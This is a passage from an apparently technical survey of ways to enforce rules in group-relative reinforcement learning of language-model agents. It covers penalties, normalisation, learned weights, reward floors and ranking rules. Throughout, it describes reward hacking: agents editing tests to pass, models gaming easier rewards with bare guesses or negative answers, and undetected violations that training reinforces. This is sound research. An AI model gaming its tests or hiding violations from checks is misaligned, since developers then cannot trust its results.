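Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowers the violation's effective weight, because the combined spread grows more than tenfold. The task score's weight changes more, falling almost to zero.

The formula also gives little influence to a signal that varies little. *Two is better than one* (2026) tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two reward signals. Accuracy held its peak through training when the signals were normalised separately, but peaked early and then declined when they were added before normalisation.

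Girgis and colleagues also prove that when rewards are added before they are normalised, changing one weight can change the effective weights of the others. Suppose an agent must neither edit the tests nor use the network, and the developer raises only the penalty for editing. This changes the spread of the combined reward, which also divides the task score and the network penalty, so their effective weights change too. If attempts that edited the tests have above-average rewards, the higher penalty narrows the spread and strengthens the other two signals. If those attempts have below-average rewards, it widens the spread and weakens the other two signals.

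Within one group, the new divisor scales the task score and the network penalty by the same factor, so their balance stays the same. But the factor differs from group to group, so the balance can shift once training combines the groups. Normalising each term separately first removes this effect. In Girgis and colleagues' version, the weights must add up to 1, so raising one still lowers the others, but by a known amount.

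### How normalising first can reverse an order

Normalising first gives a violation a steady weight relative to the normalised task score, but its price in task-score points then changes from group to group. Rearranging the formula for A shows that, within a group, it ranks trajectories exactly as adding first would with the penalty

p* = (w_v / w_q) · std(q) / std(v)

In the running group, equal weights correspond to a penalty of 0.69. V1 and V2 get −0.28, V3 gets −0.58, and C4 and C5 get −0.61. Training discourages all three violators, but it discourages the compliant attempts C4 and C5 more.

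The implied penalty shrinks when the task scores are close together. Suppose four trajectories score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, and only the last breaks the rule.

| | Adding first, p = 1 | Normalising first, equal weights | Normalising first, w_q = 0.6, w_v = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each compliant trajectory | +0.58 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Violator | −1.73 | 0 | +0.35 |

Adding the task score and violation penalty before normalising puts the violator far below the others. Normalising them separately and weighting them equally gives an implied penalty of 0.02, which equals the violator's lead in task score, so all four advantages are zero. Any extra weight on the task score then gives the violator the highest advantage.

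This happens because the violator is the only trajectory that broke the rule and the only one with a different task score. The two signals are therefore identical once normalised, and would be even if the lead were 0.0002. Raising p from 1 to 1,000 before normalising the penalty wouldn't help. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the order under MO-GRPO, which they present as an advantage because developers don't have to tune the scale of each reward. For a penalty, it means that developers can express how serious a violation is only through the weights.

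*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write image captions, likewise shows that two attempts with the same total reward can get different advantages under separate normalisation. It treats the difference as useful information about trade-offs. But if the developer designed the total to reflect how heavily a violation should count, separate normalisation overrides that choice.

The same cancellation occurs in an example from *GDPO*, where two of three attempts earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these attempts non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised signals cancel exactly. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that this happens whenever every attempt in a group earns exactly one of two pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose one reward is for passing the tests and the other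 is for not editing them. If a task's tests contradict each other, every attempt that edits them may pass and every honest attempt may fail, so the group provides no signal against editing them.

A large enough violation weight prevents the reversal. If ρ is the correlation between task scores and violations in a group, the violators' average advantage is

√( (1 − f) / f ) · (w_q·ρ − w_v)

Since ρ can't exceed 1, this average is never positive when w_v is at least as large as w_q, however much the violators gain. Ranking every violator last takes more. With one rule and groups of size G, it is enough for w_v to be more than √(G/2) times w_q, which is twice as large for groups of eight. (The reason is that a lead can't exceed √(2G) times the spread of the task scores, and std(v) can't exceed 0.5.)

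Even then, a violator can have a positive advantage if most of the group broke the rule. Suppose the only compliant attempt and one violator both score 0.4, and six other violators score 0.2. With a weight of 1 on task score and 2 on violations, the compliant attempt gets an advantage of +7.02, but the violator that scored 0.4 gets +0.98.

### Results with fixed weights

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate from English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to raise the readability score by not writing in the target language. The share of its English-to-Chinese translations that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7%. With MO-GRPO, the share fell to 5.6%.

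Ichihara and colleagues then added a penalty of 10 for output that wasn't in Chinese. The share of such output fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, a difference of about five sentences out of 851. So when a program could detect the violation, a large penalty accounted for most of the reduction under either procedure. The penalty was part of the readability score, so this didn't test normalising violations separately. They also acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style.

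Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on a tool-calling task, with one reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls and another of 0 or 1 for the required format. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without division by the spread produced the correct format 0% of the time, perhaps because a small reward has too little effect on training without that division.

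In a second experiment, the models solved mathematics problems and earned a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit 2.1% of the time when trained with GRPO and 0.2% when trained with GDPO. Accuracy was also higher with GDPO, at 53.1% against 50.2%. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another.

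Restricting the length reward to correct answers gave more control. GDPO's accuracy on AIME then rose to 57.7%, but 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit. This method puts correctness ahead of the length limit. A developer who wanted to put a rule first would have to give the task reward only to answers that follow the rule.

### Learning the weight during training

Girgis and colleagues adjust the weights during training to meet a target rate for each violation. For each batch of trajectories, the basic update is

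new weight = old weight + step size × (violation rate − target)

with a minimum of zero. This is a Lagrangian method, a standard way of maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit.

The first comparison of the two procedures used a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The target rate for each violation was 1%, and each run was repeated with five random seeds. Adding the task score and violations before normalising enforced both constraints more strongly than intended. Violation rates fell close to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned weights were small. Normalising each separately before adding let the rates rise towards 1% and made training more stable.

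With fixed weights, adding the task score and lava penalty before normalising made lava visits almost as rare as possible, even when the penalty had a weight of only 0.01. The cancellation described in the previous section probably explains this, because when all eight attempts reach the goal or none does, the lava penalty may be the only difference between them. A developer who wants no violations might prefer that result, but the agent also reached the goal less often, and changing the weight gave little control over the trade-off.

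The opposite happened on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan four seconds of driving. The constraints were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each with a target of 99% compliance. The main reward combined progress, comfort and similar qualities. The table shows results on 450 real scenes chosen to be difficult, with every score between 0 and 1.

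| Training | Drivable-area compliance | No at-fault collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal weights, adding first | 0.625 | 0.891 | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Equal weights, normalising first | 0.661 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Hand-chosen weights, adding first | 0.643 | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.463 |
| Hand-chosen weights, normalising first | 0.765 | 0.932 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
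| Learned weights, adding first | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Learned weights, normalising first | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.891 | 0.986 | 0.721 | 0.737 |

With fixed weights, the model made more progress but left the drivable area more often than before training. This happened even with the hand-chosen weights, which put 0.8 on the drivable area and 0.05 on the main reward. When all the planned routes in a group comply equally, adding the rewards before normalising cancels the 0.05 weight and reinforces progress at full strength. Normalising each reward before adding them keeps the weight at 0.05, which fits the much smaller loss of compliance with that method.

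The same effect appeared with learned weights. When rewards were added before being normalised, the weight on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, but compliance stayed below the target while progress kept improving. When signals were normalised before being added, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as its weight did.

Learning the weights mattered more than the order of the steps. Learned weights raised drivable-area compliance by about 26 percentage points over equal weights under either procedure, while normalising first added another four points, or about 18 scenes. Normalising first had a similar advantage on 5,462 synthetic scenes, where compliance was 0.830 against 0.784, so the advantage is probably real. No method reached 99% compliance on the synthetic scenes.

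PPO-Lagrangian also learns its weights, but uses them with PPO instead of GRPO. It caused fewer collisions than the best group-relative method, but stayed on the drivable area less often and made less progress. Its overall score was lower on the real scenes and slightly higher on the synthetic ones (0.536 against 0.516). For driving, there is no clear evidence that group comparison enforces constraints better or worse than PPO, though it does not need PPO's second network.

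Girgis and colleagues also compared their method with GDPO on school mathematics problems. They made shorter answers the main reward and correctness a constraint. Their 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of the problems right, against 76.8% for GDPO, whose answers were about half as long. PPO-Lagrangian got 89.1%.

### When an easier reward takes over

The October 2026 study by Li and colleagues reports much worse results for a learned weight, but it constrained a different signal. They rewarded models for solving mathematics problems correctly and for doing something easier, either answering in under 200 tokens or giving a negative final answer. The negative-answer reward imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The table shows the share of problems each trained model solved in at least one of four attempts.

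| Training reward | Short answers, 1.7B model | Short answers, 4B model | Negative answers, 1.7B model | Negative answers, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Both, added first | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Both, normalised first | 15.1% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Learned weight on the easier reward | 14.0% | 22.2% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Easier reward only for correct answers | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

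Under the first three combinations, the models learned to give a bare guess of about nine tokens or to make nearly every answer negative. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with pass-or-fail rewards, training ends in this behaviour whenever the total reward treats both signals alike and the second is easier to earn. The proof covers GRPO with and without division by the spread, but not MO-GRPO. They calculate that MO-GRPO can settle on either behaviour, depending on how often the two rewards coincide and where training starts.

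The learned weight failed partly because it was applied to the wrong signal. The constraint required at least half of the answers to earn the easier reward, but didn't require any to be correct. Once the models met that requirement, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the models didn't recover. Girgis and colleagues made correctness the constraint, which may be why their models kept solving problems as their answers got shorter. The two studies are compatible, but a developer has to constrain whatever the model must not lose, and do so before the model stops producing it.

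A fixed weight of 0.1 on the easier reward wasn't reliable either. With the negative-answer reward, the 4-billion-parameter model still solved 61.6% of the problems, but the smaller one solved only 4.0%. Adding the rewards before normalising cancels the weight in groups with no correct answer, which weaker models produce more often. Normalising each reward first would keep the weight at 0.1 in those groups, but the study tested that procedure only with equal weights.

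The remedy that worked was to give credit for the easier reward only when the answer was correct. To choose which reward to protect, Li and colleagues train briefly on each one alone and pick the one that changes the model least, on the theory that large changes are a sign of shortcuts. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested. Verma reached the same conclusion about conditional credit after four variants of GDPO failed to beat a simpler baseline. Verma's evidence is weaker because one run ran out of memory and another was unstable.

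### A target rate does not rank trajectories

A learned weight controls only the average rate of violations, so it doesn't ensure that a violator ranks below the compliant trajectories in its group. In the group with scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the violator gets a positive advantage when the violation weight is below the task weight. The method allows this by design, because its target permits some violations.

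The average can also hide violations that are concentrated in a few tasks. If one task in a hundred has contradictory tests, an agent could edit the tests in every attempt at that task and still meet a target of 1%. Because every attempt in those groups would break the rule, the normalised violation signal would be zero, and changing its weight would have no effect.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same method to train robots. It criticises adding before normalising because high-reward trajectories can still be favoured when they exceed the safety limit. Normalising first with a learned weight doesn't rule this out within a group, since the weight depends only on the average safety cost.

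Setting the target to zero would stop the weight from falling. If violations continued, the weight would eventually pass the threshold that puts every violator last in mixed groups, and then keep rising. Because the weights add up to 1, the task score would count for less and less, even in groups without violations. Girgis and colleagues warn that a target the model can't reach may also stop progress on the other constraints. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, which keeps the rule out of the reward, normalises the performance signals separately but gives every violator the same fixed negative advantage.

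## Ranking rules that place every violator last

Penalties and learned weights put violators last only if they are large enough for the group being compared. A developer can avoid tuning their size by building the order into the rule that assigns rewards. Such a rule ranks every compliant attempt above every violator and uses the task score only to rank attempts with the same compliance status.

The idea comes from evolutionary optimisation. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, compares them two at a time, and builds the next generation from the winners. Engineers who wanted the designs to respect limits, such as the maximum stress in a beam, often subtracted a penalty and had to tune its size for each problem. In *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (2000), Kalyanmoy Deb replaced the tuned penalty with three rules:

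1. A design that meets the constraints beats one that doesn't.
2. If both designs meet them, the one with the better objective wins.
3. If neither does, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The third rule lets a population with no acceptable designs improve. A genetic algorithm of this kind uses only the order, because the loser of a comparison isn't copied. GRPO also uses each reward's position relative to the mean, which Deb's scoring formula doesn't settle. In terms of rewards, the formula gives a violator the lowest compliant score in the group minus the severity of its violation. Suppose the only compliant attempt in a group of eight scores 0.5, six violators have a severity of 0.1, and one has a severity of 5. The six mild violators get 0.4, which ranks them below the compliant attempt. But the serious violation pulls the mean down to −0.2, so each mild violator gets an advantage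 of +0.6.

### One floor for all violators

The simplest rule gives every violator the same reward c, which is lower than any score a compliant attempt can get:

r = q if v = 0

r = c if v = 1

The order is correct because every compliant reward is above c. The rule also gets the sign right. If m is the average task score of the compliant attempts, the group's mean reward is (1 − f)·m + f·c. Subtracting it from a violator's reward gives

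c − (1 − f)·m − f·c = −(1 − f)·(m − c)

This is negative whenever at least one attempt complies, and dividing by the spread doesn't change the sign.

In the running group, with the floor c at −0.1, the three attempts that edited the tests each get −0.36 before division. C1 gets +0.74, C2 +0.34, C3 +0.14, and C4 and C5 −0.06. A penalty of 0.5 had left V1 and V2 with small positive advantages. The floor works better because it removes everything a violator gained by breaking the rule, whereas a penalty only subtracts from the task score. In the worst case for a group of eight, a floor of −0.1 is enough to make every violator's advantage negative, while a penalty had to exceed 7.

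There is little reason to set the floor much lower. A floor of −10, like a penalty of 10, makes the compliant attempts' advantages nearly equal after division by the spread.

The floor has to replace the whole reward, including any bonuses. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained models that read images and text to handle harmful requests safely. Its reward gives 70% of its weight to a judge's score, 20% to working through enough distinct reasoning steps, and 10% to correct formatting. An answer that the judge considers unsafe loses most of the 70%, but can still earn the other 30% in full. It would then outrank a safe answer that has the wrong format, too few steps, and a judge's score below 0.43. This may be rare in practice, since models usually learn a required format quickly.

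### Separate reward bands

Bands keep the classes apart while preserving some differences within each. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published a method of this kind for coding agents called Behavioral Self-Rewarding. It refines the pass-or-fail reward from the tests in four steps:

1. Run the tests and split the group into passes and failures.
2. Have the model compare pairs within each class, and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts, giving strong preferences more weight.
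3. Turn the scores into a bonus b between −1 and 1. Scores close to the class average get a bonus of zero, and the other bonuses are centred so that they add up to zero.
4. Give each pass a reward of 1 + a₁·b and each failure a reward of a₀·b.

The developer chooses nonnegative a₀ and a₁ such that a₀ + a₁ < 1. Every pass then outranks every failure, because a pass gets at least 1 − a₁, a failure gets at most a₀, and a₀ is less than 1 − a₁.

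In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues set a₀ to 0.15 and a₁ to 0, so only failures received a bonus. The table shows the share of tasks solved on two benchmarks of issues from real software repositories.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | SWE-bench Verified, with bonus | SWE-bench-Live, tests only | SWE-bench-Live, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
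| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

The gains are small but appear in every row. They seem to come from the comparisons, because random bonuses of the same size left the 14-billion-parameter model at 30.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Giving bonuses to passes as well as failures produced 33.1%, no better than giving them to failures alone. The reported uncertainty covers repeated evaluations of each trained model, not repeated training, so the one-point gain for the larger model could be due to chance.

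This method classes attempts as pass or fail rather than as compliant or violating. In the running group, V1 and V2 edit the tests and then pass all of them, so they would share the upper band with C1. To enforce the rule, a developer would have to split the group by whether each attempt edited the tests, and then use the task score within the compliant band.

In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reward bands for actual safety rules. They trained language models to plan tasks for simulated robots, with rules such as never overloading a ferry. A program checks each plan and puts it in one of five classes, from worst to best: unreadable, breaks a safety rule, contains an impossible action, fails to reach the goal, or succeeds. Each class has its own range of rewards. Among plans that break a safety rule, the reward is higher the later the first violation occurs. That position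 is measured against the length of a reference solution, so a plan can't get a higher reward simply by being short.

The ranges may touch at their edges, so the best plan in one class can tie with the worst in the class above. A small gap between the ranges would prevent this. Unreadable plans also rank below unsafe ones, so an unsafe plan can have a positive advantage if most of its group is unreadable. That was probably uncommon, because Fan and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on valid plans, and neither model then produced any unreadable plans in the tests.

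Across four kinds of task with 50 test problems each, GRPO with this reward reduced safety violations from 4.0% to 0.5% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 6.5% to 2.0% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's success rate rose from 87% to 95.5%, and the smaller model's rose from 72% to 85.5%. The study didn't train with a plain penalty for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the bands.

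### Sorting by compliance first

When rewards come from ranks, a developer can write the sorting rule so that every violator ranks last. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, January 2026) does this for mathematics and logic problems with a method called RLRR. It puts correct answers ahead of incorrect ones, then sorts the correct answers by length in steps of 2,048 tokens, shortest first. A reward model that ranks several answers at a time orders the answers within each step and the incorrect answers.

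The same argument works with compliance in place of correctness. If n attempts comply, they take the first n places, and the violators take the rest. Any reward that decreases from each place to the next therefore gives every compliant attempt a higher reward than any violator, however the reward model scores them.

RLRR turns the ranking into rewards in two ways. The pure version uses the same formula as *ArenaRL*, so rewards fall in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last. The hybrid version gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then adds a rank-based bonus of at most 0.1, so every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

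| Training | Mathematics, 1.5B model | Logic, 1.5B model | Mathematics, 8B model | Logic, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4% | 12.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| RLRR, pure | 55.5% | 18.8% | 64.1% | 61.9% |
| RLRR, hybrid | 55.4% | 24.8% | 65.9% | 64.8% |

RLRR did better than ordinary GRPO throughout, but it also used a ranking model that GRPO lacked. A separate test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model isolates the effect of sorting. Removing the rule that correct answers come first lowered average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% to 45.7%, while leaving out the sorting by length barely changed it. The correctness rule may have had a small effect because Niu and colleagues had already trained the ranking model on examples in which every correct answer outranked every incorrect one, so the rule only had to fix the model's remaining mistakes. It would probably matter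 more with a judge that often prefers violators.

### Comparing only attempts with the same status

A pairwise judge can't prefer a violator to a compliant attempt if it never compares the two. The algorithm is a round robin with a check in front:

1. Check each attempt for violations.
2. In every pair with one violator, give the win to the compliant attempt without asking the judge.
3. Ask the judge about the remaining pairs.
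4. Use each attempt's win rate as its reward.

Suppose a group has k violators. Each compliant attempt gets at least k wins, one against each violator. A violator can beat only other violators, so it gets at most k − 1 wins. Every violator therefore ranks below every compliant attempt, even if the judge's verdicts are inconsistent. The judge also has fewer pairs to settle, only 13 of 28 in the running group.

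The judge can also apply different criteria to each class. Wu and colleagues ask the judge which of two failed attempts made more useful progress, and which of two successful ones was more efficient and made the more targeted fix. The judge sees the correct patch, which the agent never sees, and reads the agent's actions but not its reasoning. For a rule violation, a developer could ask which of two violators did less damage, or skip the comparison and record a loss for both, which again puts every violator at the common floor, with a win rate of zero.

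A group that contains only violators needs separate treatment, because ranking it would still put a violator first. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes training an agent for robots and smart toys. Several judges rank groups of eight candidates, but if every candidate fails a fixed check, training skips both the ranking and the update for that group. In other groups, the judges weigh constraints together with completing the goal, staying in character and avoiding repetition, so the skipping rule alone doesn't put a violator last when other candidates comply. The paper doesn't test skipping separately.

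Another design removes violators before the comparison starts. In *Novel or Not?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose training examples for an agent that searches for earlier inventions relevant to a patent application, using a filter followed by a tournament. The filter rejected trajectories that lacked a required document or took too many turns, which cut 10,000 trajectories to 6,321. The tournament compared the rest in pairs on four quality scores, and a trajectory won if it was better on at least three. The top 3,000 or so became the training set. An agent trained on them cited 18.2% of the references the patent examiners had used, compared with 12.0% for an agent trained on 3,000 random trajectories from the same pool.

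The filter guarantees that no rejected trajectory wins, however good its scores are. But the agent learned by imitating the chosen examples, so rejected trajectories had no influence on it. If a developer removed violators from a GRPO group in the same way, training wouldn't reinforce them, but it wouldn't directly discourage them either. Keeping them in the group and giving them all the same minimum reward does directly discourage them.

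### Last place with a positive advantage

Ranking all the violators last doesn't ensure that their advantages are negative. Suppose six of eight attempts break the rule, and the developer sorts by compliance first and assigns evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0. The mean reward is always 0.5, but the violators in third and fourth place get 0.714 and 0.571, so their advantages are positive. Dividing by the standard deviation makes them +0.65 and +0.22. At least one violator gets a positive advantage whenever five or more of the eight attempts break the rule, because there are then too few compliant attempts to fill the top half. Win rates from a round robin have the same problem if the judge ranks the violators consistently.

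Bands can fail in the same way. With a₀ at 0.15 and one pass in a group of eight, the best failure can get a reward of 0.15. The failures' bonuses add up to zero, so the group's mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, which is less than the best failure's reward. This may be useful in Wu and colleagues' setting, since a failed attempt that nearly fixed the bug can be worth learning from. But if the lower band held violators, training would reinforce the most successful violation.

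Choosing a smaller a₀ fixes these bands. If at least one of G attempts is in the upper band, the mean is at least 1/G, so any a₀ below 1/G keeps every advantage in the lower band negative. For groups of eight, a₀ must be below 0.125. The hybrid version of RLRR meets a similar condition because its incorrect answers get at most 0.1. The pure version relies on a separate limit on advantages.

The remedy for rank rewards is to treat violators as tied and give each the average of the places they occupy. Six violators in places three to eight then all receive a reward of 0.357, which is the lowest in the group and below the mean.

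| Rule, in groups of eight | Best violator when at least one attempt complies | When all eight break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Common floor | always negative | no signal |
| Centred bands, a₀ = 0.15 | can be positive if only one complies | reinforces the best violators |
| Centred bands, a₀ below 0.125 | always negative | reinforces the best violators |
| Rank rewards, violators in order | positive if five or more break the rule | reinforces the top four |
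| Rank rewards, violators tied | always negative | no signal |

The bands in the table rank compliant attempts above violators. A developer who uses bands should also skip groups with no compliant attempt, for the reason given in the last column. Narrowing the violators' band doesn't help in those groups, because dividing by the group's spread magnifies even tiny differences when nothing else varies.

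### What a floor cannot distinguish

A common floor treats changing one expected value in a test the same as deleting a customer's database. If seven attempts change the test and one deletes the database, all eight get zero advantage, even though the deletion is much worse.

A reward that reflects severity can be much better than one that ranks all violators equally last when the agent starts in violation. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that controls a simulated power grid with overloaded lines. Recovery takes several actions, so even a good action usually leaves some lines overloaded. Giving every state with an overload the same minimum reward would leave the agent with no credit until the last step.

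Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on nine difficult scenarios, using three rewards. The first reflected how far each overload had fallen, with a penalty if any remaining overload grew. The second depended only on whether the result was full recovery, safe progress or failure. The third counted the overloads the agent had cleared. During training, a simulator blocked any action that created an overload or made one noticeably worse. They then removed this protection and measured how often the agent restored the grid.

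| Training reward | Recovery without protection |
|---|---|
| No training | 77.8% |
| Severity of each overload | 84.4% |
| Three verdicts | 73.3% |
| Number of overloads cleared | 66.7% |

Only the reward based on severity improved the model. The gain was modest, but on 15 scenarios not used in training, the trained model recovered 14 times, compared with nine for the untrained model. The two cruder rewards made the model worse, perhaps because it had come to rely on the simulator to block its mistakes.

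This is good evidence for grading severity when the agent inherits the violating state, but weaker evidence for doing so when the agent chooses a forbidden action. Reducing an overload from 50% to 10% is progress towards a safe grid, whereas an agent that edits one test instead of five has still made the results unreliable. If all the attempts in a group edit tests, a graded reward reinforces the smallest edit, and the agent may settle on small edits instead of stopping.

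A developer can keep some information about severity without reinforcing violators. Suppose compliant attempts get at least 1 and violators get between 0 and 0.1, with milder violations scoring higher. In a group of eight with both compliant attempts and violators, the least favourable case is one compliant attempt at 1, one violator at 0.1 and six violators at 0. The mean is 0.1375, so even the mildest violator has a negative advantage. More generally, in a group of G attempts, the range of violators' rewards has to be less than 1/(G − 1) of the gap between the lowest violator reward and the lowest compliant reward. Training then discourages serious violations slightly more than mild ones, if it skips groups in which every attempt broke the rule.

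If an agent nearly always breaks the rule, skipping those groups would discard most of its groups. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) addresses a similar problem with an agent that answers questions about driving. A reward for correct answers alone provides no signal on questions that the model can't answer yet, so an incorrect answer with at least one valid tool call earns a small reward, which is more than a correct answer earns without a tool call. The paper accepts this reversal because the agent first has to learn to use its tools. A developer with a hard constraint couldn't accept ranking a violator above a compliant attempt.

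Fine-tuning on compliant examples before reinforcement learning is a safer way to get mixed groups. For JoyInside, Li and colleagues exclude any example in which the agent broke a rule, even if it later corrected the mistake, and a high score from the judge can't override a failed check. They keep examples in which the agent recovered properly from an environment failure, such as a device timing out, so the model can learn to recover from problems without seeing its own violations rewarded.

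### A driving planner that got worse

Girgis and colleagues tried an all-or-nothing reward in their driving experiments on NAVSIM, using the benchmark's own overall score. This score drops to zero if the planned route causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, goes in the wrong direction or runs a red light, so all violators share a common floor. Any other route gets a score for progress, comfort and similar qualities. They trained one planner on this reward with GRPO and another with PPO, and tested both on the same difficult real scenes as their other planners.

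| Score | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO, all or nothing | PPO, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0.953 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| Drivable-area compliance | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.731 |
| Correct direction | 0.978 | 0.947 | 0.945 |
| Progress | 0.836 | 0.944 | 0.862 |
| Overall | 0.651 | 0.612 | 0.589 |

With GRPO, the overall score, which training was meant to raise, fell from 0.651 to 0.612. The planner made more progress but caused more collisions. On synthetic scenes, the overall score fell from 0.444 to 0.381. Girgis and colleagues attribute the declines to the reward dropping to zero after any violation, which gives the planner no gradual feedback about which constraint to improve.

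That explains why the planner didn't learn to comply, but not why it caused more collisions, since a floor never gives a colliding route a positive advantage if another route in its group complies. The groups where every route complied could explain the increase. Only progress and comfort varied in those groups, and GRPO's division by the spread turned small differences in progress into large advantages. The planner could have learned to drive further on easy scenes and then done the same on hard ones. The floor did nothing to counteract this in groups where every route broke a rule. The planner's routes also moved away from human drivers' routes, with an average error 2.7 times as large as before.

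Group comparison can't fully explain the decline, because PPO's score also fell during training. The floor wasn't unusually bad among the simple rewards either, since most GRPO runs with fixed weights ended with lower scores. Only the learned weights improved on the starting score.

All-or-nothing rewards worked well for the Sudoku puzzles in *AdaC-GRPO*, where the training schedule made groups with both valid and invalid answers common. These mixed groups are the ones in which a floor teaches the model to comply. The NAVSIM result suggests that developers should check how many groups are mixed before relying on a floor, and watch the violation rate on difficult tasks as well as the average reward.

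### When the violation check is wrong

These rules rely on the violation check, so its mistakes directly affect training. Suppose all eight attempts in a group comply and have the same task score, but the check wrongly flags one. That attempt receives the floor reward, and its advantage after division by the group's standard deviation is −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight. The other seven get +0.38 each.

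A penalty produces the same advantages in that group, but when task scores vary, wrongly flagging a high-scoring attempt does more harm under a floor. Suppose the check flags the three violators in the running group and also wrongly flags C1, the best honest attempt. C1's reward is still 0.09 above the mean with a penalty of 0.5, but 0.23 below it with a floor of −0.1, so training with the floor discourages the only attempt that fixed the bug completely and honestly.

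False alarms matter most when violations are rare. If 1% of attempts break the rule, and the check catches every violation but also flags 1% of the attempts that comply, about half of the flagged attempts comply with the rule. False alarms may also follow a pattern. A check that flags any command mentioning the test folder would punish agents for reading or running the tests, and they might learn to submit patches without testing them.

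The better a check is at catching ordinary violations, the more training reinforces the ones it misses. Suppose the check catches V2 and V3 but misses V1. Without the check, V1's task score is 0.34 above the group's mean of 0.66. When V2 and V3 drop to a floor of −0.1, the mean falls to 0.40, and V1 is 0.60 above it. After division by the spread, V1's advantage rises from about +1.0 to +1.5.

The Gemini run used a penalty, but the same thing could happen under a floor, which ranks every violator last. An attempt that announces its violation would fall to the bottom of the group, while one that hides it would keep its full task score and gain from the lower group mean. For "do not edit the tests", a developer can compare the test files before and after each attempt instead of relying on the agent's account. A rule against misleading a customer has no such simple check, so a judge has to decide,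 and a floor increases the harm from each of the judge's mistakes. In that case, a moderate penalty may be better until the developer has measured the judge's error rate.

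## Corrections applied after normalisation

A floor or a sorting rule changes the rewards before GRPO compares them. A developer can also let GRPO finish its calculation and then change the advantages themselves. The simplest correction of this kind subtracts a fixed amount K from every violator's advantage:

A = (q − mean(q)) / std(q) − K·v

Only the task scores go through the normalisation here. The penalty doesn't contribute to the spread, so it escapes the ceiling that the spread imposes on penalties in the reward. In the running group, the advantages are:

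| Penalty K | V1, V2 | V3 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4, C5 | Sum of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.01 | +0.71 | +1.01 | −0.19 | −0.78 | −1.38 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.01 | −0.29 | +1.01 | −0.19 | −0.78 | −1.38 | −3 |
| 3 | −1.99 | −2.29 | +1.01 | −0.19 | −0.78 | −1.38 | −9 |
| 10 | −8.99 | −9.29 | +1.01 | −0.19 | −0.78 | −1.38 | −30 |

Applying a penalty of 10 to the reward gave V1 an advantage of only −1.28. Subtracting 10 from V1's advantage after normalisation gives −8.99. This also leaves C1's advantage 2.39 above C4's, whereas the penalty in the reward had shrunk that gap to 0.17.

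The K that a developer needs depends only on the group size. In a group of eight, no normalised score can exceed 2.65, and no two can be more than 4 apart. Any K above 2.65 therefore makes every violator's advantage negative, and any K above 4 also ranks every violator last. (For groups of size G, the two limits are √(G − 1) and √(2G).)

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also makes its adjustment after normalisation. It gives correct answers to mathematics problems a bonus for differing from earlier correct answers, and adds the bonus after normalisation so that its size doesn't change. If the bonus were added to the reward instead, GRPO would subtract any part shared by all the answers, and variation in the rest would change the standard deviation by which GRPO divides the correctness reward. Only correct answers can earn the bonus, so it never lifts an incorrect answer above a correct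 one. With the bonus, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.1% to 51.1%.

### Advantages that no longer sum to zero

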